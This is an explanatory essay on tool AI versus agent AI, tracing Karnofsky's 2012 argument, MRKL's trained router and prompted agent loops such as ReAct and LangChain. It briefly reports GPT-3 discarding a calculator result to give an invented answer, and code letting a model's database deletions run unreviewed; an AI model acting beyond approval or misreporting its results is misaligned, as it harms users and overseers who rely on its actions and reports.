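# From MRKL to LangChain: routers, wrapper libraries and the choice between tool and agent

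## What separates a tool from an agent, and what is a wrapper?

A language model is a program that continues text. On its own it cannot search the web, use a calculator or change a record in a database, so programmers write ordinary code around it, called a wrapper, to do those things. Two wrapper designs appeared in 2022. The Israeli company AI21 Labs published MRKL, which used a trained router to decide which program should handle an input. A few months later, free libraries such as LangChain did much the same job with a written prompt and a loop. This change is relevant to an older argument in AI safety about whether developers can keep AI systems as tools that give advice and leave the acting to humans.

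### A model behind an API

In 2022, most programmers who used a large language model reached it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The model itself ran on the computers of the model provider, the company that had trained it. OpenAI launched the best-known of these APIs in June 2020 to give customers access to its GPT-3 models, and described it as a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface (OpenAI, 2020).

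The phrase is close to literal. The customer's code sent a string of text, the prompt, and received a continuation, which ended the exchange. In a sample request in OpenAI's documentation, the prompt asks for a tagline for an ice cream shop. The reply is a small bundle of data whose useful part is one unfinished line about a sweet tooth running wild at a creamy ice cream shack. The line stops there because it reached its 16-token limit (a token is a word or a piece of one).

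The model also keeps nothing from one request to the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide current in 2026, still describes each request as "independent and stateless". In its example of a knock-knock joke, the developer's code has to resend "knock knock" and "Who's there?" along with "Orange" for the model to respond sensibly. The University of Cambridge's course page *Keeping track of information* tells students that "YOU must manage" whatever has to carry over. OpenAI now offers to store conversations, but a developer who chains replies together still pays for all the earlier text each time.

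The model also could not take actions. The API returned text to the program that had called it, and that program determined what happened next. The model could output "I have emailed your landlord" without any email having been sent.

### Google Maps and Watson

The standard account of tools and agents is ten years older than MRKL. It comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which Holden Karnofsky posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2012. The post mainly explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-directed, did not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI. One of his objections was that the institute seemed to assume an advanced AI would be an agent.

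His example of a tool is Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each one on things like distance and traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and look at another before the car goes anywhere. His example of an agent is Watson, IBM's question-answering system, as it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where it chose an answer and spoke it. Watson would be a tool if it instead showed a person its top candidate answers with a score beside each.

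Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by their instructions. Both first calculate, from the data they have, which action would maximize some quantity. A tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, reporting the action, its likely effects and the other actions that scored well, while an agent executes the action. Programmers can choose between these if they can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, and Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software allowed this. He hoped that a very capable AI in tool mode would be extremely useful and much safer, since nothing in its instructions would give it a reason to trick anyone.

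He thought a tool should treat its data as fixed, but he allowed that it might have a short list of safe, pre-approved actions for collecting more, such as querying Google. So a system that only looks things up can still count as a tool under his definition.

Somebody else could add the missing step, a worry that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had already debated by email. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype and supported the institute, argued that a powerful system that only answered questions would be unstable, because someone could connect a trivial "master" program to it, on purpose or through a bug. His example was a program that repeatedly queried it for which packets to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere. A few days later Karnofsky sketched a "Google Maps AGI" in a few lines of code that predicted and scored the outcome of every possible action,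 then reported the best one. Tallinn asked whether it was not "rather trivial" to turn this adviser into an actor by adding a main loop. "Probably though not definitely," Karnofsky answered, doubting that a program that could only send packets would achieve as much as a well-funded human. He had also remarked that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which is "neither easy nor tempting" for a reasonable person.

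In the comments under Karnofsky's post, a system administrator described turning tools into agents as part of their job. They would write a script that answered a question, wait until it answered reliably, then give it the power to act with as little human input as possible. The administrator called this "a natural progression", and added that only long experience and many errors had taught them to do it without making a mess.

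Karnofsky also became less confident in the tool approach. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarizes a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which gives his reasons. He thought reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, might produce an effective agent more easily than an effective tool. Reinforcement learning and deep learning also made it very hard to see how a system reached its conclusions. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. These reasons concern how people build the part of a system that calculates, while Tallinn's concerned what happens after the calculation, which text-only APIs leave to outside developers.

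### One line of code

Take an invented case. A shop keeps its customers in a database, and an employee who does not know SQL, the language for querying and changing databases, types: "Remove customers who haven't ordered since 2019." A programmer has written a short program that sends this request to a language model, together with a description of the tables. The model returns a command:

```
DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2020-01-01';
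```

In one version of the program, the code around the model looks like this:

```
command = ask_model(table_description + request)
print(command)
```

The employee sees the command on the screen and can run it, ask a colleague about it or drop the idea. Perhaps "remove" meant removing people from the mailing list, and the colleague notices. In Karnofsky's terms the program is a tool. Now change the second line:

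```
command = ask_model(table_description + request)
database.execute(command)
```

The rows are deleted before anyone has read the command. The model's parameters, the prompt and the reply are the same in both cases, and the provider's computers do the same work. The difference is a line of code that the provider did not write and would not see on its own machines.

A loop takes a few more lines:

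```
text = table_description + request
while True:
    command = ask_model(text)
    if command == "DONE":
        break
    result = database.execute(command)
    text = text + command + result
```

The code assumes that the prompt tells the model to write DONE when the job is finished. It runs each command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, so the next command can depend on earlier results. For example, the commands might count the old customers, find that some of them have unpaid invoices, and delete only the rest. The last line supplies the memory that the API lacks. This cycle is called an agent loop, and it is roughly the main loop that Tallinn had in mind. A language model combined with code that carries out the steps it writes is a system that can act.

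The match with Karnofsky's scheme is imperfect, and the difference weakens the tool version. His tool shows the scores it gave to possible actions, their expected consequences and the runners-up. A language model continues the text and does not have to score any actions before it writes a command, so the employee gets a line of SQL with no forecast of what it will do. Another commenter on the 2012 post raised the related problem that people may follow a complicated plan without really understanding it. If the employee pastes in every command unread, the result is the same as passing the model's output straight to `database.execute`, only slower.

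There are also options between only printing commands and running any command. The programmer can give the program a database account that can read but not write, so the loop can look up data but not delete it. That might still count as a tool under Karnofsky's allowance for safe data collection.

### Inside the wrapper

The wrapper is everything in those programs except the model. It builds the prompt, reads the model's reply, runs whatever the reply calls for and passes the result to the user or back to the model. Many people now call it a scaffold, as in the 2024 survey *Scaffolded Language Models with Language Supervision for Mixed-Autonomy*, or a harness.

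Programmers call the functions that a wrapper runs on the model's behalf "tools". *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024), another survey, defines a tool for a language model as a function interface to a computer program that runs outside the model, where the model generates the call and its inputs. The definition borrows from one for tool use in animals, which requires the object to be external to the animal. The survey's toy example is plus_one, a function that takes 1 and returns 2. A web search, a database, a second language model or a question put to the user also fits the definition.

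*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) divides such a tool into a name, documentation, an optional list of inputs, and an executable function. The model works from the descriptions, which are included in its prompt as text, and is not given the function itself. It calls a tool by writing the tool's name and some inputs in an agreed format, and the wrapper then runs the function.

"Tool" has two meanings here. Tool AI, in Karnofsky's sense, is a whole system that informs or advises people and leaves the acting to them. A callable tool is a single function that a model can ask a wrapper to run. *OpaqueToolsBench* notes that researchers use the term large language model (LLM) agents for models that call tools repeatedly in pursuit of a goal, so a system with many callable tools is often an agent rather than a tool AI. Google Maps is a tool AI, but when a self-driving delivery van requests a route from it,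 the route lookup is a callable tool and the van is an agent.

One way to get a model to write its calls in the agreed format is few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples of a task at the start of the input, followed by a new case to complete. The examples don't change the model itself, so they have to be included in every request. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested this method in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, typically using 10 to 100 examples. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Larger models tended to benefit more from examples. On many other tasks, few-shot prompting still did much worse than models trained on thousands of examples.

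The examples in a wrapper's prompt can teach the model a format as easily as a task. If a few examples show an arithmetic problem followed by a line such as "Calculator: 17*23", the model will usually write a similar line when given a new problem. The wrapper detects the word "Calculator", computes 391 and inserts it into the text.

Prompt tuning sounds similar but works quite differently. A model first turns each piece of its prompt into a list of numbers, called a vector. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put extra vectors that correspond to no words in front of the text, and trained them on labelled examples while the model's own weights stayed frozen. The method beat GPT-3's few-shot prompting by a large margin, and it matched retraining the whole model once models had billions of parameters. One frozen model could then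 serve many tasks, each with its own small set of vectors.

Training the vectors means tracing errors back through the model's internals, which a customer who only sends and receives text can't do unless the provider offers it as a service. That customer can still write examples in a prompt. MRKL's router is trained, while LangChain relies on written prompts.

### Who gets to choose

When Karnofsky wrote that "the programmers" could choose between reporting an action and executing it, he was picturing one group that writes the whole program. The API split that group into the model provider, which trains the model and sells access to it, and the application developer, who builds a product or script on it. Either might want the result to stay a tool, but they have different means of keeping it one.

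The application developer can control the system's actions directly by leaving out the line that executes them, putting an approval button in front of it, or using the read-only account. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper of December 2023, considers an agent that makes a mistaken purchase. It points out that whoever deployed the system could have stopped it from acting without explicit approval, and that the user could have refused to let an AI system spend money.

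A model's provider has only indirect control over the wrappers other people build. In 2020 OpenAI reviewed every application before it could go live, asking how open-ended and how risky it was, and listed a human in the loop among the design choices that make an application safer. It also cut off customers who caused harm. OpenAI gave this control as one reason for selling access instead of publishing its models, since nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The review let OpenAI block other people's wrappers, but its purpose was to prevent spam, harassment and deception, and whether a program acted or only advised was at most one consideration.

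The distinction between a tool and an agent was easier to maintain when the wrapper, the second half of an agent, took some effort to write. By the end of 2022 anyone could download one, and it is unclear whether either the provider or the application developer can still choose between tool and agent.

Application developers do not have to use wrapper code just because it is free. Any pressure to use it has to come from elsewhere, such as competition, where Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will beat tools. A model provider seems to have less control over whether its model is used as a tool or an agent, because a program can run any database command that is clear enough for a person to paste in, and it is hard to sell the first use without also enabling the second. How much less depends on how much of the ability to act a few lines of code can add,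 and how much the model must already have.

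## How did MRKL send a question to the right module?

OpenAI used training data to teach language models when to use a calculator. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and reported that GPT-3 models often got the arithmetic wrong even after further training on worked solutions. OpenAI therefore ran a program over those solutions to insert notes for a calculator. Where a solution multiplied 4 by 2, the program added 4*2=8 between double angle brackets. Models trained on this text began to write such notes themselves. At test time, when a model had opened a note and written an expression up to the equals sign, ordinary code calculated the result in Python and inserted it in place of the model's next output. If Python could not evaluate the expression, the model carried on as usual.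 The model therefore chose when to use the calculator, but it had no other tool to choose from. The calculator could not correct errors that came from misreading a problem. In one published sample, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The model assumed that Brad gets 100, used the calculator to multiply that by 4, and answered 400 instead of 80.

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) gave a Google chat model three tools: a calculator, a translator and a search system. The model decided when to use the tools but, again, not which one. It began each output with a label, "TS" for toolset or "User", and the code passed the rest to the tools or to the person. The wrapper sent each query to all three tools and joined their results. A tool that could not read the query returned nothing, as the calculator did for "How old is Rafael Nadal?". The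 model learned when to use the tools from some 40,000 turns of dialogue in which crowdworkers used them to check and correct its statements. In a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, its first draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Miró, whose active years ended before her first solo exhibitions. The model searched for both names, repeated the search to get the next result, and replaced the claim with one about Gascoigne's background in Japanese flower arranging. It could keep searching until it addressed the user or reached a cap, which was four queries in this example. This was already an agent loop, although each step only looked something up or computed something.

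Sending every query to every tool works with three tools, if each returns nothing for input it can't parse. With dozens, it would be slow and would produce irrelevant results, because a search engine returns something for almost any string. AI21 Labs wanted dozens of tools, so it needed a component to choose among them.

### Four limits and a router

MRKL stands for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language, and AI21 pronounces it "miracle". *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) begins with the limits of the language models of the time. Those models lacked current information, such as the date or the exchange rate between the dollar and the Moroccan dirham, and private information, such as a company's client list. They also reasoned badly. GPT-3 and AI21's own general model, Jurassic-1, could add two-digit numbers but gave confident nonsense for four-digit ones. Karpas and colleagues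 expected bigger models to improve at this but never match the robustness of "an HP calculator from the 1970s".

Their fourth limit, which they call model explosion, is the cost of making language models good at many tasks. Extra training on one task (fine-tuning) makes a model better at that task than a general model, but less versatile. Several labs had responded by training one huge model on a hundred or more tasks together. That worked for inputs resembling the training tasks, but much less well for others. Adding a task was also a problem, because a network that trains on something new tends to lose its old skills, so the developer has to retrain it on the whole set. Nobody could afford to do that repeatedly, or to run a separate huge model for each task.

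Model explosion explains the design better than the other limits do. LaMDA could already look up current facts, but only after Google fine-tuned the model to do so. AI21 wanted to add abilities without changing the large model.

An MRKL system has a set of modules and a router. Some modules are neural networks, including a large general model and smaller specialized ones. Others are ordinary programs, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a call to a database. The router sends each input to the module that can best respond. That module's output can be the final answer or go on to another module. An input that suits no other module goes to the general model.

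AI21 called its own implementation Jurassic-X. According to *What an A.I. ‘Miracle’ says about the future of business technology* (Kahn and Vanian, 2022), published in *Fortune*, it sent mathematics questions to a scientific calculator, exchange rate questions to a currency converter and weather questions to a forecasting website. When the router was unsure, it used Jurassic-1, which also helped to write the sentences around a module's answer. Yoav Shoham, an AI21 co-founder and one of the MRKL authors, said the system had 55 modules.

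Karpas and colleagues list six benefits of this arrangement over a single model fine-tuned on many tasks: safe fallback, robust extensibility, interpretability, up-to-date information, proprietary knowledge and compositionality. Up-to-date information and proprietary knowledge come directly from connecting the system to outside databases. Compositionality means the system can split a question between several modules and combine their answers. The other three benefits need some qualification.

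The fallback ensures that the system always has somewhere to send a question, but the model that receives it has all the limits described at the start of the paper. If the router fails to recognize a question about today's exchange rate, Jurassic-1 will still produce a rate, and that rate will be as old as its training data. The answer is no worse than the user would get without MRKL, but the user may trust it more.

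MRKL addresses model explosion by letting AI21 add modules to an existing system. AI21 trains each module separately, so adding one does not change the others. Only the router needs retraining, which Karpas and colleagues call a relatively lightweight task. But all the modules share the router, so retraining it for one module can affect the rest. For example, a router retrained to recognize questions for a new recipe database could start sending it questions about food prices that used to go elsewhere. The system would then answer those questions worse, even though the old modules had not changed. This is the same forgetting problem in a smaller network that takes less compute to train. Karpas and colleagues do not report testing for it.

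The MRKL paper illustrates interpretability with the explanation "1+1=2 because the calculator said so". A record of which module ran, and on what input, is useful and would have exposed the mistake about Jeff and Brad at once, but it does not explain why the router picked that module.

The paper doesn't explain how the router picks a module. Karpas and colleagues call routing inputs among modules an interesting challenge and leave it "for a separate discussion". *Neural Nets + Rules = Truer Text*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the router as a trained transformer, the type of neural network that language models also use. The router reads the input and selects modules. A second transformer, called the prompt generator, then rewrites the input to suit the chosen module. For Jurassic-1, it could rephrase a request into a sentence pattern that the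 model handles especially well. For a question about general knowledge, a search component found relevant Wikipedia articles, another component picked out the useful passages, and Jurassic-1 received these together with the question.

The router had to choose a module and give it input in a form it could use. Karpas and colleagues publish no figure for how often Jurassic-X chose the right module. Their experiments test only how well it produced the input, and only for the calculator.

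### Which green energy company gained most?

AI21's demonstration question shows how the modules were meant to work together. It asked about the share prices of green energy companies over the previous month, and which had risen most. According to Plushcap's *Jurassic-X*, a machine-written summary of AI21's launch post, the system fetched information on the companies from a wiki, took the dates of the last month from a calendar, and retrieved share prices from a database. A calculator then found the largest increase, and a language model put the result into a sentence.

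No 2022 language model could have answered this question reliably alone, because the answer depends on recent prices and exact arithmetic. Answering it also takes more than one module. The database needs company names and dates to return prices, and the calculator needs those prices. The modules therefore have to run in order, with the output of one becoming the input of the next.

The system can misinterpret a question before the calculator receives it. Suppose the wiki lists two companies, one whose shares rose from $40 to $46 and another whose shares rose from $200 to $212. The second gained more in dollars ($12 against $6), but the first gained more in percentage terms (15% against 6%). The question does not specify which kind of increase it means, so the answer depends on which expression is sent to the calculator, which will compute either one correctly. The user sees one company's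 name and has to look at the steps to learn how the system interpreted "increase". Jurassic-X did display those steps, according to Plushcap's *July 2022 Summaries* (2022).

It is less clear what decided the order of the steps. VentureBeat reported Shoham's description of Jurassic-X simplifying a complex question, answering the sub-questions and gathering the results. That suggests a trained component split up each new question. Karpas and colleagues do not explain how it did this, or whether it fixed all the steps at the start or chose each one after seeing the last result, as LaMDA did. Jurassic-X was a workflow with a language model at each end if AI21's programmers wrote the sequence in advance for questions of this type, and closer to an agent loop if a network produced it.

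### Twelve, 12 and a dozen

Passing a question to another neural network is easy, because it accepts any sentence. A calculator accepts only numbers and operators, and a database only a well-formed query. Before calling either, the router has to extract exact values, called arguments, from ordinary language.

Karpas and colleagues used a language model to turn a question into an expression that a calculator could solve. "3-1=?" is already in that form, and "How much is three minus 1" is nearly as easy to convert. Google's search box handled both, but it began to fail when the wording varied more. People write "twelve", "12" and "a dozen" for the same number, and it takes some knowledge of the world to see a subtraction in "I lost one ball", "I dropped one ball" or "One ball was taken from me".

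*MRKL Systems* tested whether a language model could extract the right numbers and operation to send to a calculator. It used a version of Jurassic-1 with 7 billion parameters, compared with 178 billion in the full model. Instead of retraining the model, it used prompt tuning, which placed ten trained vectors in front of the text. The training and test problems came from templates such as "How much is 58 plus 12?", and no problem appeared in both sets, even with different wording. Since the calculator never makes a mistake, every wrong answer meant that the model had extracted the wrong numbers or operation.

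The first experiment trained the model on 40 sums of single-digit numbers and then tested it on longer ones. It answered every sum correctly at every length up to nine digits. Its accuracy on multiplication was 98% at six digits and 100% at every other length. Karpas and colleagues compare this with GPT-3's accuracy on addition without a calculator, which was 80.4% for three-digit numbers, 25.5% for four digits and 9.3% for five. GPT-3 had 25 times as many parameters, and the examples in its prompt had the same number of digits as the test question.

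The result supports using a calculator, but it is a weaker test of language understanding. A model that has learned to copy two strings of digits and put a plus sign between them should handle long strings almost as well as short ones.

The second experiment changed how the numbers were written, and copying stopped working for a model trained on digits, which scored 0.156 on number words. A model trained on words did almost as well on digits (0.987) as on words (0.988). Karpas and colleagues point to a difference in how the model represents the two, since it splits "58" and "fifty eight" into different pieces. Put another way, training on words forces a model to learn to translate, which makes copying digits easy, while training on digits doesn't require translation.

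Changes of phrasing caused less trouble. Trained only on questions of the form "How much is 5 plus 3?", the model was nearly perfect on other question forms. The exception was a phrase to complete, "The ratio of 6 and 3 is", where accuracy on division averaged 0.727 with a standard deviation of 0.465. With that much spread, some training runs must have been close to perfect and at least one must have failed. A company that trained a router once and didn't test it on this phrasing could end up with a good router or a bad one.

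Training on one operation and testing on another also gave mixed results. A model trained only on addition scored 0.96 on subtraction and 0.97 on multiplication, but 0.477 on division. A model trained only on division scored 0.23 on multiplication.

Problems with two operations were the hardest. In the last experiment, Karpas and colleagues trained the model only on 700 single-operation problems, then tested it on two-operation problems phrased in words, such as "2 times 3, plus 4". It did very well on most combinations, often scoring above 0.99, but scored 0.01 on questions like "What is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8?" A difference containing a product scored 0.202, and a difference containing a ratio 0.224. They attribute the low scores to the phrasing, which puts both operations before their numbers ("the sum of", "the product of"). But they add that phrasing can't be the full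 explanation, because a sum containing a ratio has almost the same phrasing and scored 0.784.

Training on other two-operation problems helped, but not enough. In a separate test, the researchers randomly split the 29 types of two-operation problem into two groups, trained on one and tested on the other, and repeated this ten times. The average score was above 0.9 for 22 of the 29 types. The sum containing a product scored 0.406, and "Sum A and B and multiply by C" scored lowest, at 0.288.

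Most of the failures came from gaps in the training data, which a developer can fill for a calculator. Karpas and colleagues generated their examples from a structured list of possibilities: four operations, numbers of one to nine digits, digits or words, and brackets or no brackets. A developer who notices that number words fail can generate a few hundred more problems that use them. Arithmetic was about the easiest test they could have picked. Such a list would be harder to write for a company's customer database, where employees ask for things in ways that nobody has written down.

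### Ten examples against ten vectors

Few-shot prompting is less work than training the model, and Karpas and colleagues say it would be the more natural choice. They compared it with prompt tuning. For the prompted version, they put ten examples from the training set before each test question.

When the numbers were written in digits, both methods scored 1.0 on addition at every length from one to nine digits. When they were written in words, the methods' scores diverged as the numbers got longer. The table gives the share of additions that each method got right, as Karpas and colleagues report it.

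| Digits in each number | Few-shot prompting | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.0 | 0.98 |

For nine-digit numbers, prompting got nothing right and prompt tuning got 98% right. Prompting failed partly because two nine-digit numbers contain 18 digits, and one wrong digit gives the calculator the wrong sum. But if each digit carried the same independent risk of error, the prompted model's score of 62% at four digits would imply about 34% at nine, not zero. The model was evidently also losing its place in long number words, and ten examples were not enough to correct this.

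Prompting was also more sensitive to changes in wording than tuning. With examples that all read "How much is 5 plus 3?", the prompted model scored 0.78 on "What is the sum of 5 and 3?" and 0.22 on "The sum of 5 and 3 is". The tuned model scored 1.0 and 0.993.

Karpas and colleagues concluded from this that the router needs training. They recommended training it separately for each module to extract that module's arguments, and rigorously testing the extraction for each one. They accepted that this takes resources but thought the amount was often manageable. They wanted the reliability "one would need in a production-grade system", and a prompt that fails on "The sum of 5 and 3 is" doesn't meet that standard.

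The evidence for training is solid for the model and task tested, but the conclusion is broader than that evidence supports. One limitation is the model's size, 7 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues had found with GPT-3 that larger models tend to get more out of examples in a prompt, so a score of zero from this model is poor evidence about one with 178 billion or more. Later in 2022, a method called ReAct used a written prompt to have much larger models choose which tools to call.

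The tuned model also had more data. It trained on several hundred problems, about a hundred for most lengths of number, while the prompted model saw ten examples. The ability to use more data is an advantage of training, since a prompt has limited room, but it means the table's results reflect the difference in data as well as the difference in method.

Some of the failures also have a simple fix that needs no training. A short ordinary program can convert "four hundred and twelve" into 412. If the wrapper ran it before calling the model, the prompted version would receive digits, on which it scored 1.0 at every length. A developer who met this failure would probably write that program.

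The trained model was not robust in general, either. It was reliable on the kinds of input that AI21 had included in training. Trained on digits alone, it scored 0.156 on number words, while the prompted model averages about 0.53 across the lengths in the table. The tuned scores in the table average 0.988, the same as for a model trained and tested on number words, so they almost certainly come from a model trained on number words.

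None of this tests the choice of module. A model that garbles a nine-digit number in words may easily see that the question is for the calculator and not the weather service, because recognizing a question's topic takes much less precision than copying 18 digits correctly. Karpas and colleagues showed that prompting a small model was a bad way to get exact arguments out of unusual phrasings, but it was still open whether prompting was also a bad way to route.

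Whether reliable routing required training affected who could build such systems, because customers who only bought text through an API usually could not do prompt tuning. If training was necessary, systems with many callable tools would come mainly from model providers and the few others able to run and train their own model.

### Could Jurassic-X act?

AI21 did not present Jurassic-X as an agent. NoCamels (2022) quoted Shoham as saying that language models should become "a general-purpose natural language interface to knowledge tasks". The modules the company advertised fit that description. A calculator, a currency converter, a weather service and Wikipedia all return information and change nothing. Answering the green energy question used several of them in sequence and produced a sentence for a person to read.

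As Karpas and colleagues describe it, Jurassic-X was a tool AI that could call many tools. Looking up a share price is the kind of safe data collection that Holden Karnofsky's definition allows a tool AI to do, even if it does five lookups in a row.

Other definitions would make Jurassic-X more of an agent. The newsletter AI Snake Oil describes agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if it uses tools such as web search, breaks goals into subgoals, lets a language model rather than a fixed program determine the order of events, and needs less supervision. Jurassic-X used tools and split up questions, and a neural network did the routing, so it would fall somewhere in the middle even if it never changed anything outside itself. In *OpenAI lit the spark, but real agents require more than hype* (2025), Shoham objected to how loosely companies use the word "agent" and warned that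 it could lose its meaning before the technology matured.

But Jurassic-X may have done more than look things up. Plushcap's summary of the launch post lists the ability to read and update databases in "free language" among Jurassic-X's advantages, and the summary of a July 2022 post also describes it reading and updating a customer's database. The MRKL paper mentions only access to databases, and VentureBeat reported that companies could plug in a database and extract information from it, which only requires reading. Machine summaries can introduce errors, but the summaries of two different posts both mention updating, so AI21 probably did advertise it.

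If it did, then by Karnofsky's definition Jurassic-X was an agent whenever someone asked it to change a record and it made the change without first showing the command to a person. This needs no new architecture, because the router extracts arguments from a request to change a price, such as the table, product and number, as it does from any other request. The difference lies in the module that receives the arguments, much as the difference in the shop example lay in whether the code printed the command or ran it.

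Mistakes would do more harm, though. If the router passes the wrong numbers to a calculator, the user gets a wrong sum and may notice, but if it passes the wrong product to a database update, the wrong record changes. An accuracy of 0.988, the score for number words after training on number words, would be impressive in a question-answering product, but in a system that updates records it would mean about 12 bad changes in every thousand requests. Real requests are also likely to be less tidy than template arithmetic. Displaying the steps helps only if somebody reads them before the change is made, and the July summary refers to the steps taken to reach an answer, which sounds like a record made afterwards.

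Jurassic-X had few users when the MRKL paper appeared in May 2022, so the question was mostly theoretical. A few partners were piloting the system, and the advertising group Publicis was helping to design it. Still, it is fairly clear who could choose between tool and agent. AI21 ran the model, the router and the modules, so it could have kept Jurassic-X a tool for every customer by offering no module that writes to a database, or by requiring a person to approve each change. A customer could get the same result with a read-only database account.

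AI21 had that control because it supplied the wrapper along with the model. It also sold access to Jurassic-1 alone through its developer platform, AI21 Studio, where it supplied no router and did not control the modules. A customer who wanted that model to update a database would have to build the wrapper, with only a written prompt in place of AI21's trained router.

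## How did prompting take over the router's job in 2022?

On 10 September 2022, Riley Goodside (2022) posted a prompt on Twitter that included the line "You are GPT-3, and you can't do math". It instructed the model, without worked examples, to answer calculation questions by writing Python code. Goodside copied the code into a Python interpreter, pasted the result back under the prompt, and let GPT-3 continue to an answer. When a commenter said they had seen something similar, Goodside agreed that the idea was old and said the only part that might be new was doing it by instruction "instead of training a fine-tune".

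Goodside was doing a wrapper's work by hand. Two days later the AI researcher Sergey Karayev published a script that did it automatically. According to The Decoder's *AI researchers push GPT-3's boundaries with Python*, the script ran GPT-3's code on a machine in the cloud, did exact arithmetic and returned current share prices. AI21's Jurassic-X had also fetched share prices, but with a trained router and a separate module. Karayev's users needed an OpenAI API key and an account on Replit, a website for running code.

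A Python interpreter can also do much more than a calculator. Goodside warned that the prompt would "gladly delete your hard drive if asked", and Karayev advised people not to run the script on their own computers.

### The loop, one call at a time

In the tool-call format that caught on, every line starts with a label. vgel's *GPT-3 will ignore tools when it disagrees with them* includes a full prompt of this type, generated by LangChain. The prompt first names the callable tools, in this case only a calculator, and describes each in a line. It then lists the labels: a thought, an action from the list, the input to that action and an observation, with these four repeated as often as necessary, and then a final answer. The user's question comes last.

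The code around the model can be this short:

```
text = instructions + question
while True:
    reply = ask_model(text, stop="Observation:")
    text = text + reply
    if "Final Answer:" in reply:
        break
    name, tool_input = parse(reply)
    result = callable_tools[name](tool_input)
    text = text + "Observation: " + str(result)
```

vgel asked for the floor area of a room 1065 metres wide and 88,675 metres long. On the first call, GPT-3 wrote a thought (it needed to calculate the area), the action "Calculator" and the input 1065 * 88675. Generation stopped there, and the code parsed the two lines, ran the calculator and added 94438875 as the observation. On the second call the model received all of this text and wrote a final answer with the correct number, which ended the loop. Without the calculator in its prompt, GPT-3 answered 945,937,500, about ten times too much.

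The `stop` setting tells the API to end the reply when the model is about to write "Observation:". Without it, the model would write the observation itself and invent a number. Goodside used the same technique in a longer prompt that combined Python with Wikipedia lookups. As Willison (2022) explained, generation stopped at "Out[", which is how the IPython interpreter labels a result.

Resending the earlier text on every call raises the cost. If the instructions and examples take 2,000 tokens and each step adds 150, seven calls send 17,150 tokens, compared with 2,000 for one call. In March 2023, Willison (2023) relayed a remark by the writer Matt Webb that a tenfold price cut for ChatGPT made this kind of use far more cost-effective.

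The model also doesn't have to use a result it receives. When vgel replaced the calculator's output with 1, GPT-3 gave an invented area of 9,521,875 square metres instead. It did use a false result that was only one less than the true one. Between those values it was inconsistent, using 2001, 2002 and 2003 but not 2000 or 2004. Cobbe and colleagues' calculator put its result directly into the solution, but in this loop the model writes the answer, so a correct calculation doesn't guarantee a correct reply.

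### Six examples and a weak search engine

The thoughts, actions and observations come from a method called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues at Princeton and Google published in October 2022. *ReAct* describes an agent that picks each action from a set A based on its context, the record of everything it has done and seen so far. The method enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L is all possible text. A piece of text from L is called a thought. It has no effect outside the model and brings back no observation, but it joins the context and so influences later choices. A thought might split a question into parts, note what information is missing from a page, or suggest a different search.

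Yao and colleagues used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and did not retrain it for the main tests. They tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and FEVER, which has claims to check against Wikipedia. The HotpotQA prompt contained six examples that the researchers had worked through by hand, and the FEVER prompt three. Adding more examples did not help. The model could search for a page and get its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given string, or finish with an answer. The researchers deliberately made the search weaker than standard retrieval software to make the model reason about where to look.

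They also tested the method on two simulated environments. ALFWorld is a text game in which the player does household tasks, such as finding a paper and examining it under a desk lamp. WebShop is a mock online store with 1.18 million real products, where the model must buy an item that matches a description. The ALFWorld prompts had two examples each and the WebShop prompt had one.

To isolate the effect of each part, Yao and colleagues edited the same examples. Deleting the thoughts left a prompt for acting alone, and deleting the actions and observations left one for reasoning alone, usually called chain of thought. They report that PaLM got these percentages of tasks right. The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts.

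| Test | Reasoning alone | Acting alone | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| FEVER | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| ALFWorld | not tested | 45 | 71 |
| WebShop | not tested | 30.1 | 40.0 |

ReAct beat acting alone in every test, but on HotpotQA it lost both to reasoning alone and to a plain prompt with neither thoughts nor actions. The plain prompt scored 28.7, so PaLM did slightly better from memory than with Wikipedia. The researchers read 200 of the HotpotQA attempts to find out why. Invented facts caused 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including repeating the same thought and action, and another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

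The two methods worked best together. When ReAct had not produced an answer within seven steps, the code could fall back on a majority vote among 21 reasoning-only answers, which raised the HotpotQA score to 35.1. The best system trained for that test scored 67.5.

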